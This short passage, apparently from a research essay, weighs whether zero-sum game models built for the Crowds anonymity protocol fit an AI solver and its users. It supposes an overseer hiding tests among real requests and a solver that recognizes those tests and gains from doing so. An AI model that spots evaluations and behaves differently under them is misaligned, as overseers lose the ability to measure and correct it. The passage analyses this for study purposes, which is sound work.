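Alvim and colleagues apply their games to Crowds, a protocol for anonymous communication, rather than to an AI system. The games assume that one side's gain is always the other's loss. Among a solver's users, this probably best fits an overseer who mixes tests with real requests, because when the solver recognizes a test, the overseer loses about as much as the solver gains. It fits ordinary customers less well because they also want a good answer, and disguising a request can make the answer worse, as it did when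 Liu and colleagues replaced health details with invented ones.
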